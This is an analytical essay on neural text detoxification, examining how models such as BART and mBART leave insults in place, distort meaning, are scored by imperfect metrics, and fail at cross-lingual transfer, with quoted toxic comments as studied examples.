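People often write "f#ck" or "sh*t" to get past filters. Readers recognize these words at once, but a model may not. Tokenizers tend to break rare words into several pieces, so a disguised swear word can reach the model as fragments it has rarely encountered together. The training data probably contains few disguised swear words, since the classifier that chose the toxic sentences would have missed many of them.

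Khondaker and colleagues wrote 15 texts with masked swear words and inspected the outputs by hand. The ParaDetox BART produced two rewrites that were non-toxic and kept the meaning. The BART trained on their own pairs produced eight, and their best LLaMA-2 model produced 12. The two BARTs again have the same design but different training data. With only 15 texts, though, a gap this large between them would arise by chance about one time in 20. Some of the ParaDetox BART's 13 failures may also be changes of meaning rather than surviving insults.

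They also tested the same BART on 5,000 automatically generated sentences. One classifier labelled 93.3% of its outputs non-toxic and another 84.9%, which is suspiciously high compared with two out of 15 in the hand-checked test. The automatic texts may have been easier. But *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022), on Google's toxicity classifier, describes deliberate misspelling as a common way to bypass such classifiers, so the scoring model may also miss a disguised insult that BART copies. The two classifiers also disagree with each other, as one flags about 330 of the outputs and the other about 760. The hand-checked result is more trustworthy despite its small sample, because a person can recognise a disguised insult.

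The Korean dataset in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) could help to find out where such rewrites go wrong. It links each toxic sentence with its neutral version and a disguised copy of both. Researchers can test whether a model restores the normal spelling of a disguised harmless sentence, then whether it can both restore and detoxify a toxic one. A model that fails the first test can't undo the disguise. One that passes the first but fails the second has trouble removing the insult, or doing both jobs at once. The English tests with masked swear words can't separate these problems.

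### Milder insults

BART rewrites "This is a joke, are you all f*cking r*tards?" as "This is a joke, are you all naive?" It deletes one offensive word and replaces the other, so neither copying nor unfamiliar vocabulary can explain why an insult remains. The same is true of ruT5's change from "stupid rednecks" to "stupid people".

The training pairs are a more likely cause, because people soften insults in the same way. For "delete the page and shut up", one ParaDetox worker wrote "Delete the page and stay silent", which is less rude but still impolite. Workers had to preserve the meaning, which was often an unfavourable opinion of somebody. In the Russian comment, "stupid" is part of the claim, and removing it would leave only the trivial claim that the planted story is aimed at people. A model trained on such pairs learns to replace insults with less rude wording that makes the same point.

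How much BART softens an insult varies a lot. It turns "He is a f*cking parasite" into "He is not good", which is barely abusive. The pairs don't mark how much harshness should remain, and different workers left different amounts.

### Contempt in ordinary words

BART turns "They are two faced f*cks" into "They are two faced people". This removes the swear word but keeps the accusation, "two faced", which would not be on a list of swear words.

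*ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025), which describes an entry in PAN's 2025 contest, reports a nastier example of the same problem. The system changed "Tell me how big your boobs are and I'll stop" to the same sentence with "breasts". It replaced one noun and left the harassment in place, which is far too little correction, though the paper discusses the example under overcorrection. The paper's suggested alternative, "Tell me about yourself and I'll stop", is inoffensive only because it asks for something else.

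Hallinan and colleagues studied subtler cases, using three collections of biased or hateful text. One consists of quotes from a blog where people report microaggressions, which are small slights based on a stereotype. The table gives average toxicity on the test sets, as scored by Perspective API from 0 to 1.

| Test set | Sentences | Original | condBERT | ParaGeDi | MaRCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
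| Microaggressions blog | 298 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Biased posts from a Reddit forum on microaggressions | 114 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Hate speech written to fool a classifier | 2,011 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

All three systems seem to halve or nearly halve the toxicity. But the microaggressions scored only 0.27 before rewriting, so a pass-or-fail measure like STA would accept many of them unchanged. Average toxicity can also fall even when a system fails completely on some sentences. condBERT returned a racist joke about having no time "to pick all that cotton" unchanged, and ParaGeDi only tidied its grammar. MaRCo, which uses a pair of BART models trained on toxic and non-toxic comments to locate suspect words, removed the reference to cotton. In head-to-head comparisons, people judged MaRCo's output less toxic about twice as often as the other system's.

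Even MaRCo's showcase example, which turns "Just talk like a white person" into "Just talk like a good person", is doubtful. The rewrite removes the mention of race but still implies that something is wrong with how the listener talks. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to separate the toxic part of a meaning from the rest, and suggest that missing context may be part of the reason. The cotton joke, for instance, depends on history that the sentence doesn't mention.

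Models trained on ParaDetox had almost no examples to learn from when it came to rewriting insults in clean language. The classifier that selected toxic sentences for the dataset would have missed most of these insults, and workers often gave up on rewriting the ones it did select. Logacheva and colleagues list "Obviously feminists cant be good mothers or wives" among the sentences that are impossible to detoxify.

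Training on different pairs can also help with these insults. Khondaker and colleagues tested implicit hate from ToxiGen, a machine-written collection, keeping only sentences that people had rated above 3 out of 5 for toxicity. BART left less toxicity when trained on their pairs than when trained on ParaDetox. With the hate-speech pairs from *LLM in the Loop*, a fine-tuned BART reached an automatic style accuracy of 0.95. Deleting swear words reached only 0.65, so about a third of those sentences remained toxic without the listed words. BART can evidently learn to change them, but classifiers produced all these scores, and they are least reliable on implicit abuse.

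### Does harsh criticism count as an error?

Whether "They are two faced people" is a failed rewrite depends on what detoxification is supposed to remove. Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues target only vulgar or profane language. Under their definition, the message may remain toxic after the profanity is removed, though they exclude deep insults and hatred of groups from the data. The Russian competition also counted open aggression, and Khondaker and colleagues add condescension and microaggressions.

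The crowd workers were also inconsistent about what counted as toxic. They marked "blaming everyone else for the hole that you dug is pathetic" and a complaint about "ridiculously incompetent" management as not toxic, but judged "we are country of losers and abusers" too toxic to rewrite.

The effect on the error rate can be large. The ParaDetox and cross-lingual studies include 13 example rewrites by BART in total, which fall roughly into the following groups.

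| What counts as toxic | Failures out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Swear words only | 0 |
| Swear words and insults to someone's character | 2 or 3 |
| Any disparaging remark about people or what they say and do | 7 |

The two clear insults are "naive" and "two faced", and "He is not good" is borderline. The widest rule also counts remarks such as "Your types of examples are not good" and "He will mess that up too". Researchers pick their examples, so these shares don't estimate how often BART fails. But the outputs are the same in every row, and the failure rate still ranges from zero to more than half depending on the rule.

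The widest rule is too strict, because "Your types of examples are idiotic" is a criticism and a rewrite without any criticism would be a different message. Counting only swear words would allow "two faced people" and the question about breasts, which is too lenient. The middle rule seems the most sensible for a tool that suggests a rewrite before someone posts, because it leaves people free to disapprove of each other. This fits Dementieva and colleagues' view that writers should keep the freedom to express a comment as they want within the law. A stricter rule makes more sense for a company filtering its own chatbot's replies, since a user's right to be harsh doesn't apply there.

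## Rewrites that change the meaning

A rewrite can remove the insult but also change the message. Human raters found this less often than leftover toxicity in the output of both BART and ruT5. But they counted a lost detail and a complete reversal of meaning as the same fault, so the published examples show more clearly what goes wrong.

### Five kinds of change

The examples below come from *Exploring Cross-lingual Textual Style Transfer with Large Multilingual Language Models* and from Dementieva and colleagues. The last two sentences were originally in Russian.

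| Change | Toxic sentence | Rewrite | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | "F*ck minimum security, put him in real prison." | "Put him in a real prison with minimum security." | mBART |
| Emptying | "He is a f*cking parasite." | "He is not good." | BART |
| Substitution | "After all its hard to get a job if you're stupid." | "After all its hard to get a job if you don't understand." | mBART |
| Lost claim | "Politics is one big facepalm, a herd of f*ggots conning each other." | "Politics is one big facepalm where people talk to each other." | mBART |
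| Breakdown | "What's in these people's noggins!? Apparently sh*t!" | "Apparently these people's!? Apparently!" | mT5 |

*Civil Rephrases Of Toxic Texts With Self-Supervised Transformers* (2021), an earlier study of a T5-based rewriter, sorted flaws similarly. Its labels include position reversal, hallucination (invented content) and supererogation (doing more than the task requires). These labels describe the output, and considering the offensive word's function in the original sentence helps explain it.

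In "F*ck minimum security", the swear word is the verb and means something like "forget". Most swear words in the training pairs add much less to the meaning. In ParaDetox's Reddit and Twitter comments, workers deleted common swear words about twice as often as they replaced them, so a model learns that deletion is usually safe. Here, deletion leaves "minimum security" without a verb, and adding "with" is an easy way to attach the phrase to the rest. The result is polite and fluent, but it means the opposite of what the writer wanted.

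This mBART was trained for 5,000 steps. Another mBART, trained for 3,000 steps, and mT5-base both wrote "I don't care about minimum security, put him in real prison". That rewrite keeps the demand, so mBART does not always reverse the meaning.

Models can also make errors in words outside the insult, because the decoder generates the whole sentence anew. In "Sure he should get punished, but three f*cking years?" the swear word adds nothing to the meaning, and the mBART trained for 5,000 steps deleted only that word. mT5-base wrote "He'd get punished, but three years?" Without "should", the writer no longer concedes that the man deserves punishment.

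### Why so many things become "not good"

In the published examples, BART often replaces different criticisms with the same general disapproval. Four of its 13 rewrites in the two studies, a small sample, use "bad" or "not good" where the originals had "sh*t", "idiotic", "b*tch" and "parasite". Calling someone a parasite accuses them of living off other people, and the rewrite "He is not good" drops that accusation while keeping the disapproval.

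The training pairs encourage vague rewrites. *Exploring Cross-lingual Textual Style Transfer with Large Multilingual Language Models* lists "This article is not good" among its desired results, as a rewrite of "This whole article is bullsh*t". In ParaDetox, "now i feel like an a*s" becomes "now i feel bad". A more exact replacement for "parasite" might be "freeloader" or "someone who lives off others", but different workers would choose different ones, so each would get only a little probability. "Not good" fits after almost any insult, so pairs about articles, people and jokes can all raise its probability. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, though it follows from how fine-tuning and decoding work.

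Substitution is worse than emptying because it adds a claim the writer never made. Replacing "stupid" with "don't understand" changes a lasting trait into a failure to understand something unspecified. The mBART trained for 3,000 steps produced "not smart", which is better. Dementieva and colleagues illustrate English detoxification with a similar case, in which "Its a crock of s**t, and you know it" becomes "It's quite unpleasant, and you know it". The rewrite replaces the writer's claim that something is false with the claim that it is unpleasant.

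### Claims that disappear, and one sentence that falls apart

In the line about politics, the accusation depends on an obscene verb, "на**ывающих", which means conning or cheating. The published English translation wrongly gives it a sexual meaning. The model replaced the slur with "people" and the verb with the neutral "talk", which turns an accusation of fraud into a description of conversation.

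It is unclear what data this model was trained on, because its label suggests pairs machine-translated into English, but the input is Russian. Translation may already have made the insults in those pairs less clear, so the example is weak evidence of how mBART behaves when trained on human-written Russian.

Human rewrites can lose a claim in the same way. Another desired result in the 2022 study changes "Yeah, this clowns gonna make alberta great again!" to "Yeah, this gonna make Alberta great again". Without "clowns", the only clear sign of sarcasm, the sentence reads like clumsily worded support.

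The mT5 breakdown in Russian is also hard to interpret. The output, "походу этих людей!? походу!", repeats one word of the source and drops both the question and the answer. Two mBART models handled the same input far better, ending with "apparently inhuman" and "apparently abnormal". The appendix labels both as trained on English pairs, which is hard to believe because the paper reports that English-trained models fail on Russian. These two wrote fluent Russian and changed the slangy "башке" (noggin) to "голове" (head), the kind of edit a model would learn from Russian pairs. The mT5 model's label gives no training language, so its fine-tuning may have included Russian pairs or none at all. The example therefore can't show that mT5 breaks down in a language it was trained on.

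### The same sentences in simpler systems

Logacheva and colleagues ran the same inputs through BART and three systems that need no pairs: Delete, condBERT and ParaGeDi.

| Toxic sentence | Delete | condBERT | ParaGeDi | BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "economies of venezuela, iraq, etc still sh*t" | "... still" | "... still exist today" | "... still intact" | "... are still bad" |
| "at least one party gives a cr*p about humans after birth" | "... gives a about humans ..." | "... gives a whole story about humans ..." | "... doesn't believe in human life after birth" | "... cares about humans after birth" |
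| "he hasn t done sh*t for palestine" | "he hasn t done for palestine" | "he hasn t done much else for palestine" | "He hasn't done it for palestine" | "He hasn't done anything for palestine" |
| "to suggest otherwise is stupidly inflammatory" | unchanged | "... is not necessarily inflammatory" | "Saying otherwise would be a bad thing" | "To suggest otherwise is inappropriate" |
| "because its f*cking reposted so much" | "because its reposted so much" | "because its parents have been reposted so much" | "Because it'd been so much re-enacted" | "Because it reposted so much" |

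When Delete fails, it usually leaves a gap that readers can see. condBERT fills the gap, which can hide a change in meaning. Its output "He hasn't done much else for Palestine" is a normal sentence, but it implies that the man has done something. Raters found that condBERT kept the meaning much less often than Delete did.

BART's advantage is clearest when the swear word is part of an idiom. "Gives a cr*p" means "cares", and "hasn't done sh*t" means "hasn't done anything", so replacing only the swear word with a polite synonym doesn't work. BART has to rewrite the phrase as a whole, and the pairs give it examples of people doing so.

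BART is not better than Delete on every sentence. Delete's version of the last sentence is more accurate, because in BART's the post seems to do the reposting. In the fourth sentence, BART loses the word "inflammatory", while Delete preserves the whole message only because it fails to remove anything.

Large language models can make the same mistake as condBERT when they have to edit a single word. For *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, Kyungwon Park told a model with 7 billion parameters to rewrite only the harmful part of "That was a dumb comment—think before you speak", and it wrote "That was a thoughtful comment—think before you speak". Opposites often fit the same place in a sentence, and an instruction to remove toxicity favors the polite one. Without the restriction, the model wrote "Next time, consider your words more carefully", which 26 of the 31 raters preferred.

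### Names, dates and amounts

A model can also preserve the writer's opinion but get the facts wrong. The best evidence comes from formality transfer, the related task of making formal text casual or the reverse. In *Studying the role of named entities for content preservation*, Babakov, Dale and colleagues (2022) used a fine-tuned T5 to make requests about flights, hotels and restaurants less formal. Crowd workers compared 10,287 rewrites with their originals and judged that most kept the meaning.

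The researchers examined 400 of the rewrites that had not kept the original meaning. The vast majority had lost or garbled named entities, which here include places, times and amounts. One rewrite of a request for a bus from Fresno to Sacramento left out Fresno. Another changed an order to move $1,240 into one to move $1,040. Other errors involved ordinary words, as when "I will depart from Vancouver" became "i'll go to Vancouver and get out of there".

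In *Don't lose the message while paraphrasing*, Babakov, Dale and colleagues (2023) selected 1,100 of these pairs in which the style had clearly changed. The meaning had also changed in 369 of them, about a third, and the team had to rewrite those by hand before using them as test data. That rate is high, but it applies to rewrites selected for a large change in style.

There appears to be no such count for detoxification. The rate is probably lower, since toxic comments contain fewer bookings and the training pairs favor smaller edits. BART kept Venezuela, Iraq and Palestine in the examples above. But Dementieva and colleagues show one clear failure by an mBART trained on machine-translated pairs. A Russian writer complained that "idiots like that" derail Sapsan high-speed trains. The rewrite keeps the name but says that such people derail things "like a Sapsan", so the train is now a comparison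 instead of the thing being derailed.

The 2023 study's remedy, a system called LEWIT, protects words before rewriting begins. One network marks which words to keep, replace or delete and where to insert new ones. A T5 model then writes only the missing pieces, a task close to T5's original training exercise. Of the methods tested, LEWIT did best on formality transfer where names had to be preserved.

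The evidence from detoxification is less encouraging. The lewis entry at RUSSE-2022 used the same idea with ruT5 and kept the meaning slightly less often than plain ruT5. Protecting words also can't prevent every error. For example, the rewrite "Put him in a real prison with minimum security" keeps every important word of the original except the one that expressed the rejection.

### What similarity measures miss

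Babakov and colleagues also studied the pairs whose automatic scores differed most from human ratings. The automatic scores were usually too high. In many of these pairs, the rewrite looked almost identical to the original but had one name or word wrong.

They tried to correct this by adding a score for names. If M is the original similarity score, E the overlap between the names in the two texts (shared names divided by all distinct names), and p the share of all words that belong to names, the new score is

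M′ = (1 − p)M + pE.

Suppose a model changes "The mayor told us this idiot would fix the bridge by Friday" to "The mayor told us this person would fix the bridge by Monday", and M is 0.95. The two days don't match, so E is 0. They make up two of the 24 words in the two sentences, so p is 0.083 and M′ is 0.87. With the right day, M′ would be 0.95. The wrong deadline lowers M′ by only 0.08 because the formula weights a name by its length and not by its importance.

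The correction raised the weaker measures' correlation with human judgements, from 0.10 to 0.25 for METEOR, which compares words, and from 0.22 to 0.33 for a comparison of averaged word embeddings. It made no difference to BLEURT, a BERT model trained to score similarity, which had the highest correlation in the test, at 0.56. Dementieva and colleagues later adopted BLEURT as their English content score. It is an improvement, but at this level of correlation it can still be wrong about many single sentences.

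Word overlap is even less useful when a system rewords nearly everything. Of eight Arabic systems in *AraDetox* (2026), the one that made the fewest edits still made about 94 word edits per 100 words of input. At that rate, a faithful paraphrase can share as few words with the source as a completely different message does.

For formality transfer, Babakov and colleagues used a measure that checks whether the original logically implies the rewrite and whether the rewrite implies the original. This could in principle separate some of the errors above. "He is a parasite" implies "He is not good", but not the reverse, so emptying fails one of the two checks, while the reversal about minimum security fails both.

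Implication can also fail in one direction when the detoxification is good. "This idiot would fix the bridge" implies that this person would fix it, but the polite version doesn't imply the insult. A strict measure of meaning therefore penalises the change that the task requires. The measure can be fair only if someone first decides how much of the insult counts as content.

### Is an insult part of the content?

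ParaDetox workers could give "Removing the offense will change the meaning" as a reason for skipping a sentence. Logacheva and colleagues give the example "Are you that dumb you can't figure it out?", where both the content and the form are offensive.

The insult's role in a sentence explains many of the workers' decisions about whether to rewrite it. In "some idiots no longer believe in national sovereignty", the insult only labels the people whose beliefs the writer describes, so replacing it with "people" preserves the main claim. In "xman is either an idiot or a psychopath or maybe both", the insult is the main claim, and workers gave up on rewriting it. This rule has exceptions, such as "Your types of examples are idiotic", which is in the test set although little remains without "idiotic".

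Raters in the Russian competition faced the same difficulty. Their guideline allowed only inevitable losses of meaning, and each rater had to decide whether losing an opinion was inevitable, so their modest agreement on content is unsurprising.

These raters gave the human-written references a content score of 0.82 and two ruT5 entries 0.87. Each entry had 875 sentences, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But those two entries also left far more toxicity in place than the references did. The people probably lost more meaning partly because they removed more abuse, and the models' higher scores probably don't reflect a better understanding of the comments. A higher content score can simply mean that a model removed less toxicity.

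The most workable approach is to treat an opinion as content and its abusive force as style. An opinion has a target, a direction (for or against) and usually a reason, and a detoxifier should keep all of these while lowering the force. "He lives off other people" would be an acceptable rewrite of "He is a f*cking parasite". "He is not good" would not, because it drops the reason, though this is a much smaller error than praising the man. An insult that gives no reason, such as "You're a f*cking waste of space", may contain nothing to keep except disapproval.

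Softening a message can remove information, because the force of a complaint can show how serious it is. If a tool softens every complaint to a company or a government, serious grievances look minor. In one of Park's examples, the writer says "You're a liar and a fraud. Everyone knows you're fake." The unrestricted rewrite mentions a possible misunderstanding and suggests that the two of them "clarify the situation". Of the 31 raters, 23 preferred the more local edit, "You're not being entirely honest, and some might have concerns about your authenticity". That edit also changes the meaning, since "everyone knows" becomes "some might have concerns".

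A rewrite can use neutral wording without weakening a complaint. For example, "He hasn't done anything for Palestine" is as severe as the original. A rewrite is more likely to change the meaning when the instructions treat the subject itself as toxic. *Text Detoxification* (2025) prompts a language model to remove "politically sensitive material" along with insults and threats, but also to preserve "the original viewpoint and emotional tone". No rewrite of an angry comment about a government can do both.

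Dementieva and colleagues call for "extreme care" with automatic rewriting of users' comments, and weakened complaints are a good reason for it. A writer who is shown "He is not good" as a suggestion can refuse it or add the missing reason, but if a platform makes the change without asking, the weaker complaint appears under the writer's name.

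## Training in one language and rewriting in another

Most languages have no corpus of toxic sentences paired with neutral rewrites. Because mBART and mT5 were pretrained on dozens of languages, either model might be able to detoxify Russian after fine-tuning on English pairs. This is called zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, because the model gets no training pairs in the second language. It failed in both directions when researchers first tried it between English and Russian. Later methods work better, but most need a translation system.

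### The 2022 experiment

In *Exploring Cross-lingual Textual Style Transfer with Large Multilingual Language Models*, the researchers fine-tuned each model on pairs in one language and tested it in both. These are the automatic scores in the language without training pairs. The number after mBART is the number of training steps.

| Trained on | Tested on | Model | STA | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
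| English | Russian | mT5-small | 0.805 | 0.225 | 0.430 | 0.077 |
| English | Russian | mT5-base | 0.838 | 0.276 | 0.506 | 0.115 |
| English | Russian | mBART, 3,000 | 0.923 | 0.395 | 0.552 | 0.202 |
| English | Russian | mBART, 5,000 | 0.900 | 0.299 | 0.591 | 0.160 |
| – | Russian | Delete | 0.532 | 0.875 | 0.834 | 0.364 |
| Russian | English | mT5-small | 0.776 | 0.521 | 0.535 | 0.169 |
| Russian | English | mT5-base | 0.906 | 0.365 | 0.696 | 0.171 |
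| Russian | English | mBART, 3,000 | 0.547 | 0.778 | 0.888 | 0.299 |
| Russian | English | mBART, 5,000 | 0.806 | 0.484 | 0.864 | 0.242 |
| – | English | Delete | 0.810 | 0.930 | 0.640 | 0.460 |

Every model did worse than the Delete baseline. In the language they were trained on, the same models had a J between 0.36 and 0.62.

The researchers write that the models "produce the same or almost the same sentences" in the other language, so the toxicity stays. This explanation doesn't fit most of the table. Duplicate, which returns every sentence unchanged, has an STA of 0.02 on the English test set. The model closest to copying, the Russian-trained mBART with 3,000 steps, has an STA of 0.547. If 45% of its outputs are toxic, and 98% of unchanged inputs would be toxic, then at most 46% of its outputs can be exact copies. If 46% were copies, the rest would have an average SIM of about 0.59, so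 many of them must have changed a lot.

The English-trained models copy their input even less. On Russian, the classifier passed 81% to 92% of their outputs as non-toxic, compared with 56% to 72% for models trained on Russian pairs. But their SIM is only 0.225 to 0.395. The classifier passes these outputs because most of the original sentence, including the insult, is gone.

Both failures make J low, so a low J doesn't show which one occurred. A model that copies its input can still write the second language but doesn't remove the insult. A model that loses the content can no longer write a usable sentence in that language, and its high STA isn't evidence that it recognises insults. The study's appendix adds little evidence, since its few Russian outputs have the doubtful labels discussed earlier.

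The preprint concludes that fine-tuning in the target language is "inevitable". In the published version, Moskovskiy and colleagues changed this to "currently inevitable", which is easier to defend with one set of experiments.

### Wrong language or lost content?

An English-trained model might also rewrite a Russian insult as a polite English sentence. None of the four scores measures the language of the output, but the way the researchers measured SIM is a clue to whether this happened.

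For Russian, SIM uses LaBSE, cut down to its English and Russian vocabulary. LaBSE gives a sentence and its translation similar embeddings, so a faithful English translation of a Russian comment should have a fairly high SIM. mT5-base scored 0.276, which suggests that its output was worse than a translation. It may have written fragments, or stock English phrases unrelated to the input.

The same argument doesn't work in the other direction. The English SIM comes from a network trained on English paraphrases, so it wasn't trained to place a Russian sentence near its English equivalent. The Russian-trained mT5-base had a SIM of 0.365 on English, and its outputs could have been good Russian, bad English or a mixture. A program that identifies languages would easily have shown which, and studies of zero-shot generation now routinely report the share of outputs in the correct language.

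### How fine-tuning damages the other languages

Xue and colleagues had already seen mT5 switch to English by mistake in question answering. They fine-tuned it on English passages, where each answer is a phrase from the passage, and then tested it on passages in other languages. It answered "six years" where the Spanish text had "seis años", and it turned the Russian "хлоропласт" (chloroplast) into "chlorопласт". They call this accidental translation. In the small and base models, it was involved in at least half of the answers that did not occur in the passage.

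Their explanation is that every correct output during fine-tuning is in English. Each training step makes English words slightly more likely and other words slightly less likely, until English becomes the most probable output for any input. In detoxification, the loss function described earlier would have the same effect, because it rewards the model for repeating most of the input, and the repeated words are always English.

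In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation*, Vu, Barua and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned mT5 to summarise English articles and tested it on Russian ones. The small model wrote in Russian 0.0% of the time, and the largest, with 13 billion parameters, did so 57.5% of the time. Even the largest model was writing mostly in English characters by the first checkpoint, after 5,000 steps. The mT5 models in the 2022 detoxification study trained for 40,000 steps, though with different data and batch sizes.

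The detoxification scores also show some signs of forgetting. When training increased from 3,000 to 5,000 steps, the English-trained mBART's SIM on Russian fell from 0.395 to 0.299, and the Russian-trained mBART's SIM on English fell from 0.778 to 0.484. J in the training language hardly changed. The evidence is limited because it compares only two training lengths.

A test on Tatar, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia, supports the same conclusion. Alimova, Monogov and colleagues (2026), in *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages*, fine-tuned a multilingual detoxifier on growing numbers of Russian or English pairs. Its Tatar scores first improved, then levelled off or fell after about 5,000 Russian or 7,000 English pairs.

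### When languages look too much alike

Li and Murray (2023), in *Why Does Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation Fail?*, give a more specific explanation. They compared mT5's internal representations of the same sentence in different languages and found that fine-tuning on one language made these representations more similar. This helps with classification. If "I am happy" and "Je suis content" get the same representation, a model that has learned to label the first as positive will also label the second as positive.

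For writing it is a problem, because the correct outputs differ. Li and Murray express this as label overlap. For n pairs of parallel sentences in a source language s and a target language t,

d(s, t) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[l(cₛⁱ) = l(cₜⁱ)],

where l(c) is the correct output for input c and the bracket counts as 1 when the two outputs are identical. Sentiment classification has an overlap of 100%. Summarisation in five languages had 0.13%, mostly names and numbers. Detoxification between English and Russian must be close to zero, since even most names are spelled in a different alphabet. If the two inputs look the same to the decoder, it has no way to know which alphabet to use.

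Their remedy is to fine-tune on two languages instead of one, so that the model doesn't learn to write in a single language whatever the input. This reduced accidental translation by 68% on average. For Russian detoxification, it would mean adding pairs in another language, such as Spanish, to the English ones. Alimova and colleagues' results are compatible with this idea, since training on 14 languages together gave a higher Tatar score than training on any one of them except French. However, the combined set was also 14 times larger.

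Large language models without a separate encoder have a related problem. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) examined which words scored highest at each layer of Llama3-8B. English words dominated the early and middle layers whatever the language of the prompt. When the output was correct, words in the target language overtook them in the last few layers. When the model wrongly answered in English, this switch had failed. mBART and mT5 were not pretrained mainly on English, so they may not work this way.

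### How much was due to the settings?

mBART has a language token at the start of its output, which ought to prevent accidental translation. Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024), in *Key ingredients for effective zero-shot cross-lingual knowledge transfer in generative tasks*, expected this to give it an advantage over mT5. They fine-tuned both models on English summarisation and question answering and tested them in several other languages, including Russian. The token made no clear difference, and the two models performed about equally well.

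The learning rate mattered far more. Models trained at a high rate learned the English task but then answered everything in English, while those trained at a lower rate mostly wrote in the right language and did almost as well in English. The rates that worked were about 0.0001 for mT5-base, 0.00001 for mT5-large and 0.000001 for mBART. The 2022 detoxification study tried rates from 0.00005 to 0.001. That range includes the best rate for mT5-base, but the best rate for mBART is 50 times lower than the bottom of the range. The batch sizes and tasks differ, so these rates don't transfer exactly.

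Chirkova and Nikoulina also tested a version of mBART already fine-tuned for translation. It did badly on both tasks, often writing in the wrong language. The 2022 study links to the same type of checkpoint, so its mBART results may reflect an unlucky choice of checkpoint more than mBART itself.

These results do not prove that plain zero-shot detoxification would work with better settings. Summaries and short answers are different from rewrites, and a model could write perfect Russian and still fail to recognise a Russian insult. The 2022 paper explains its results by saying that the models cannot carry the pattern of toxic and non-toxic text from one language to another. But its experiment is weak evidence for this, because the models may have been too damaged to show whether they could.

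### Keeping the model in the right language

To reduce forgetting, Xue and colleagues added one multilingual pretraining example for every 100 task examples. For the small and base models, this cut the number of answers not found in the passage by more than 70%. Vu and colleagues also found that mixing in unlabelled text helped a lot where forgetting was severe. But in Chirkova and Nikoulina's tests, mixing in such text often lowered performance, perhaps because their lower learning rates had already prevented most of the forgetting.

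Another approach is to freeze some or all of the network during fine-tuning. Vu and colleagues froze all of mT5 and trained only 100 artificial tokens placed before the input. The small model then wrote Russian 10.1% of the time instead of never, and the largest 84.4% instead of 57.5%, but mT5 learned the English task less well. In *mmT5*, Pfeiffer, Piccinno and colleagues (2023) built a variant of mT5 with a small separate module for each language. They froze the modules and part of the decoder during fine-tuning, and the share of summaries in the correct language rose from 7% to 99%. However, this method requires pretraining a new model.

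Freezing part of the decoder did not help an ordinary mT5. Chirkova and Nikoulina similarly found that freezing the decoder and the vocabulary helped mBART consistently but not mT5. The difference in pretraining would explain this, because mBART's decoder can already write whole texts, while mT5's still has to learn to and can't if it is frozen.

An easier fix is to change the decoding step. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined the points where the model Qwen3-8B was at risk of switching languages. At these points, a word in the wrong language was the most probable choice 57% of the time, but a word in the right language was among the top three 99% of the time. The paper proposes blocking the unwanted languages so that the model chooses from the remaining words. For Russian this could be simple, because a program can recognise Latin letters. Blocking them would make the model write "chlorопласт"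 entirely in Cyrillic, but it wouldn't restore content that the model had already lost, and names like "YouTube" would need exceptions.

### Translating there and back

Back-translation avoids the problem of writing in a new language by never asking the detoxifier to do it. To clean a Russian comment with an English detoxifier, a program

1. translates the comment into English,
2. rewrites the English version with a model trained on English pairs, and
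3. translates the result into Russian.

Translating a Russian comment into English, detoxifying it and translating it back requires no Russian pairs and no further training, but every comment takes three model runs instead of one. The 2022 study tried this with mBART as the detoxifier and two translators, Google's and the openly available FSMT.

| Translator | Tested on | STA | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
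| Google | Russian | 0.675 | 0.669 | 0.634 | 0.284 |
| FSMT | Russian | 0.737 | 0.633 | 0.731 | 0.348 |
| Google | English | 0.678 | 0.762 | 0.568 | 0.284 |
| FSMT | English | 0.744 | 0.746 | 0.893 | 0.415 |

With FSMT, back-translation clearly beats the best zero-shot models, which reached 0.202 on Russian and 0.299 on English, but it still scores below Delete in both languages. This comparison is partly unfair, because translating twice rewords even the harmless parts of a sentence, and every change of wording lowers SIM. But the classifier also still labelled 26% of the FSMT outputs toxic in each language.

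The method is still the standard point of comparison. PAN kept it as a baseline in its 2025 contest, and *SynthDetoxM* (2025) built it from the group's English BART and NLLB, a translation model for 200 languages.

### What translators do with profanity

Swear words are hard to translate because their literal meaning often has little to do with what they express. The English translations of the Russian examples in the 2022 study show this.

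| Russian | Published translation | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Долбо**изм" (an obscene word for idiocy) | "Stupidity" | The obscenity is gone |
| "А нахрена тогда ты здесь это писал?" (roughly "Why the hell did you write this here, then?") | "Why the f*ck did you post it here?" | The swearing is stronger |
| "Е*анутые" (an obscene word for crazy people) | "F*ckers" | The obscenity stays, but "crazy" is lost |

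The last word also occurs in another example in the same table, where the translation, "f*cked up people", keeps more of the meaning.

The harm such an error does in back-translation depends on which of the two translations introduces it. If the first translation weakens an obscenity, the detoxifier has less to remove, though the sentence may lose some meaning. If it makes a mild word stronger, the detoxifier can still remove that word. If it turns an accusation of cheating into a sexual remark, as the published translation of the line about politics did, the detoxifier may rewrite the sentence flawlessly but keep the wrong meaning. The second translation is riskier for toxicity, because no later step checks for rude words it adds.

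A toxicity check on the final Russian text would catch some of these errors. It would need a classifier for Russian, though, and a language without paired data may not have a good classifier.

### Translating the training pairs instead

A developer can also translate the whole English corpus once and fine-tune a model on the result. For ParaDetox, this means translating roughly 20,000 pairs before training, after which each comment takes a single run of the model. Dementieva and colleagues tested this approach in their 2023 study, and a model trained this way produced the garbled complaint about Sapsan trains.

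A model trained on translated pairs learns the translator's errors. If the translator drops the obscenity from the toxic half of a pair, the two halves may be almost identical, and the pair trains the model to copy. If the translator adds a rude word to the neutral half, the pair trains the model to write one. Models also pick up smaller habits. Chirkova and Nikoulina's models, trained on translated French summaries, learned to begin with the masculine article "un" even when the subject was a woman.

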